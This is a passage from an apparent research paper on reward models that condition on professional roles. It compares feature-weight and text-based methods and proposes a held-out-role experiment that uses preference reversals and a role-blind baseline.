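| Features with unrestricted weights (PReF, RFM) | Needs ten or more choices, then works, even for reversed tastes | Fits the examples by distorting other weights |
| Text (RewardAnything, P-Check, RoleRM) | Works from a description | Works if the description states the duty, less reliably from the role's name |

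Text is the only input that can distinguish two new roles before anyone has labelled a comparison or chosen attribute levels, so reward models that use it should score best in any zero-shot test. They will probably do worst on duties that make a response less helpful in the ordinary sense, such as a doctor's duty to refuse to share results. Small reward models should have more trouble with such duties than large general-purpose models, as they did with reversed criteria.

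Any method that only reweights features should do well on pairs of roles whose concerns add up, and fail on pairs that create a duty neither role has alone. A text model should handle common combinations, such as a doctor treating a relative, because people have written about them, but do worse on rare ones.

### An experiment that would test this

A suitable experiment could use 40 roles, grouped into eight families of five, such as health, teaching and law. Each round would leave out two families, so that a model tested on doctors had never trained on nurses. Four rounds would test every role once. As with raters, the number of roles matters more than the number of comparisons per role. If accuracy varies from role to role with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is about 3.2 points with 10 roles and 1.6 with 40.

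Training should leave out some pairs of roles but still include each role in those pairs. In half of the omitted pairs, the two roles' concerns should simply add up, and in the other half, combining the roles should create a new duty.

The test should include preference reversals, in which the same two responses have opposite labels under two roles. For example, when someone asks for help with a crashing program, a hint is the better reply from a tutor, while a corrected program is the better reply from a colleague. A model that ignores the role will get exactly one of the two right. Counting a reversal as correct only when the model gets both roles right would lower the expected score for random guessing to 25%. *PairPref* (2026) uses a similar design for personal preferences, offering the same four replies in a situation where the assistant should apply a remembered preference and in one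 where it should set the preference aside.

Reversals matter because ordinary pairs would inflate every model's score. Ma and colleagues describe an overlap between personal needs and ordinary good advice, and this overlap is likely to be larger for professional roles. The experiment therefore needs a role-blind baseline, a reward model trained on the same comparisons with the role removed.

Researchers should also test every text-conditioned model with four versions of the input: the role's name, a paragraph describing the role, a list of its duties, and a description of a different role. If the list helps much more than the name, the model can apply duties but doesn't infer them from the role. If the description of a different role helps just as much as the correct one, the model isn't using the role.

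Several practitioners and several of the people they serve should label each pair. Where the two groups disagree, the experiment should report accuracy against each group's labels separately, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement. The models with feature weights should then receive 5, 10 and 20 labelled comparisons for each new role. If the argument from users to roles is right, their accuracy on roles with a new duty should rise on pairs that resemble the examples and fall on pairs decided only by warmth or candour. A rise on both would count against the argument, because it would mean that the features already contained something close to the new duty.
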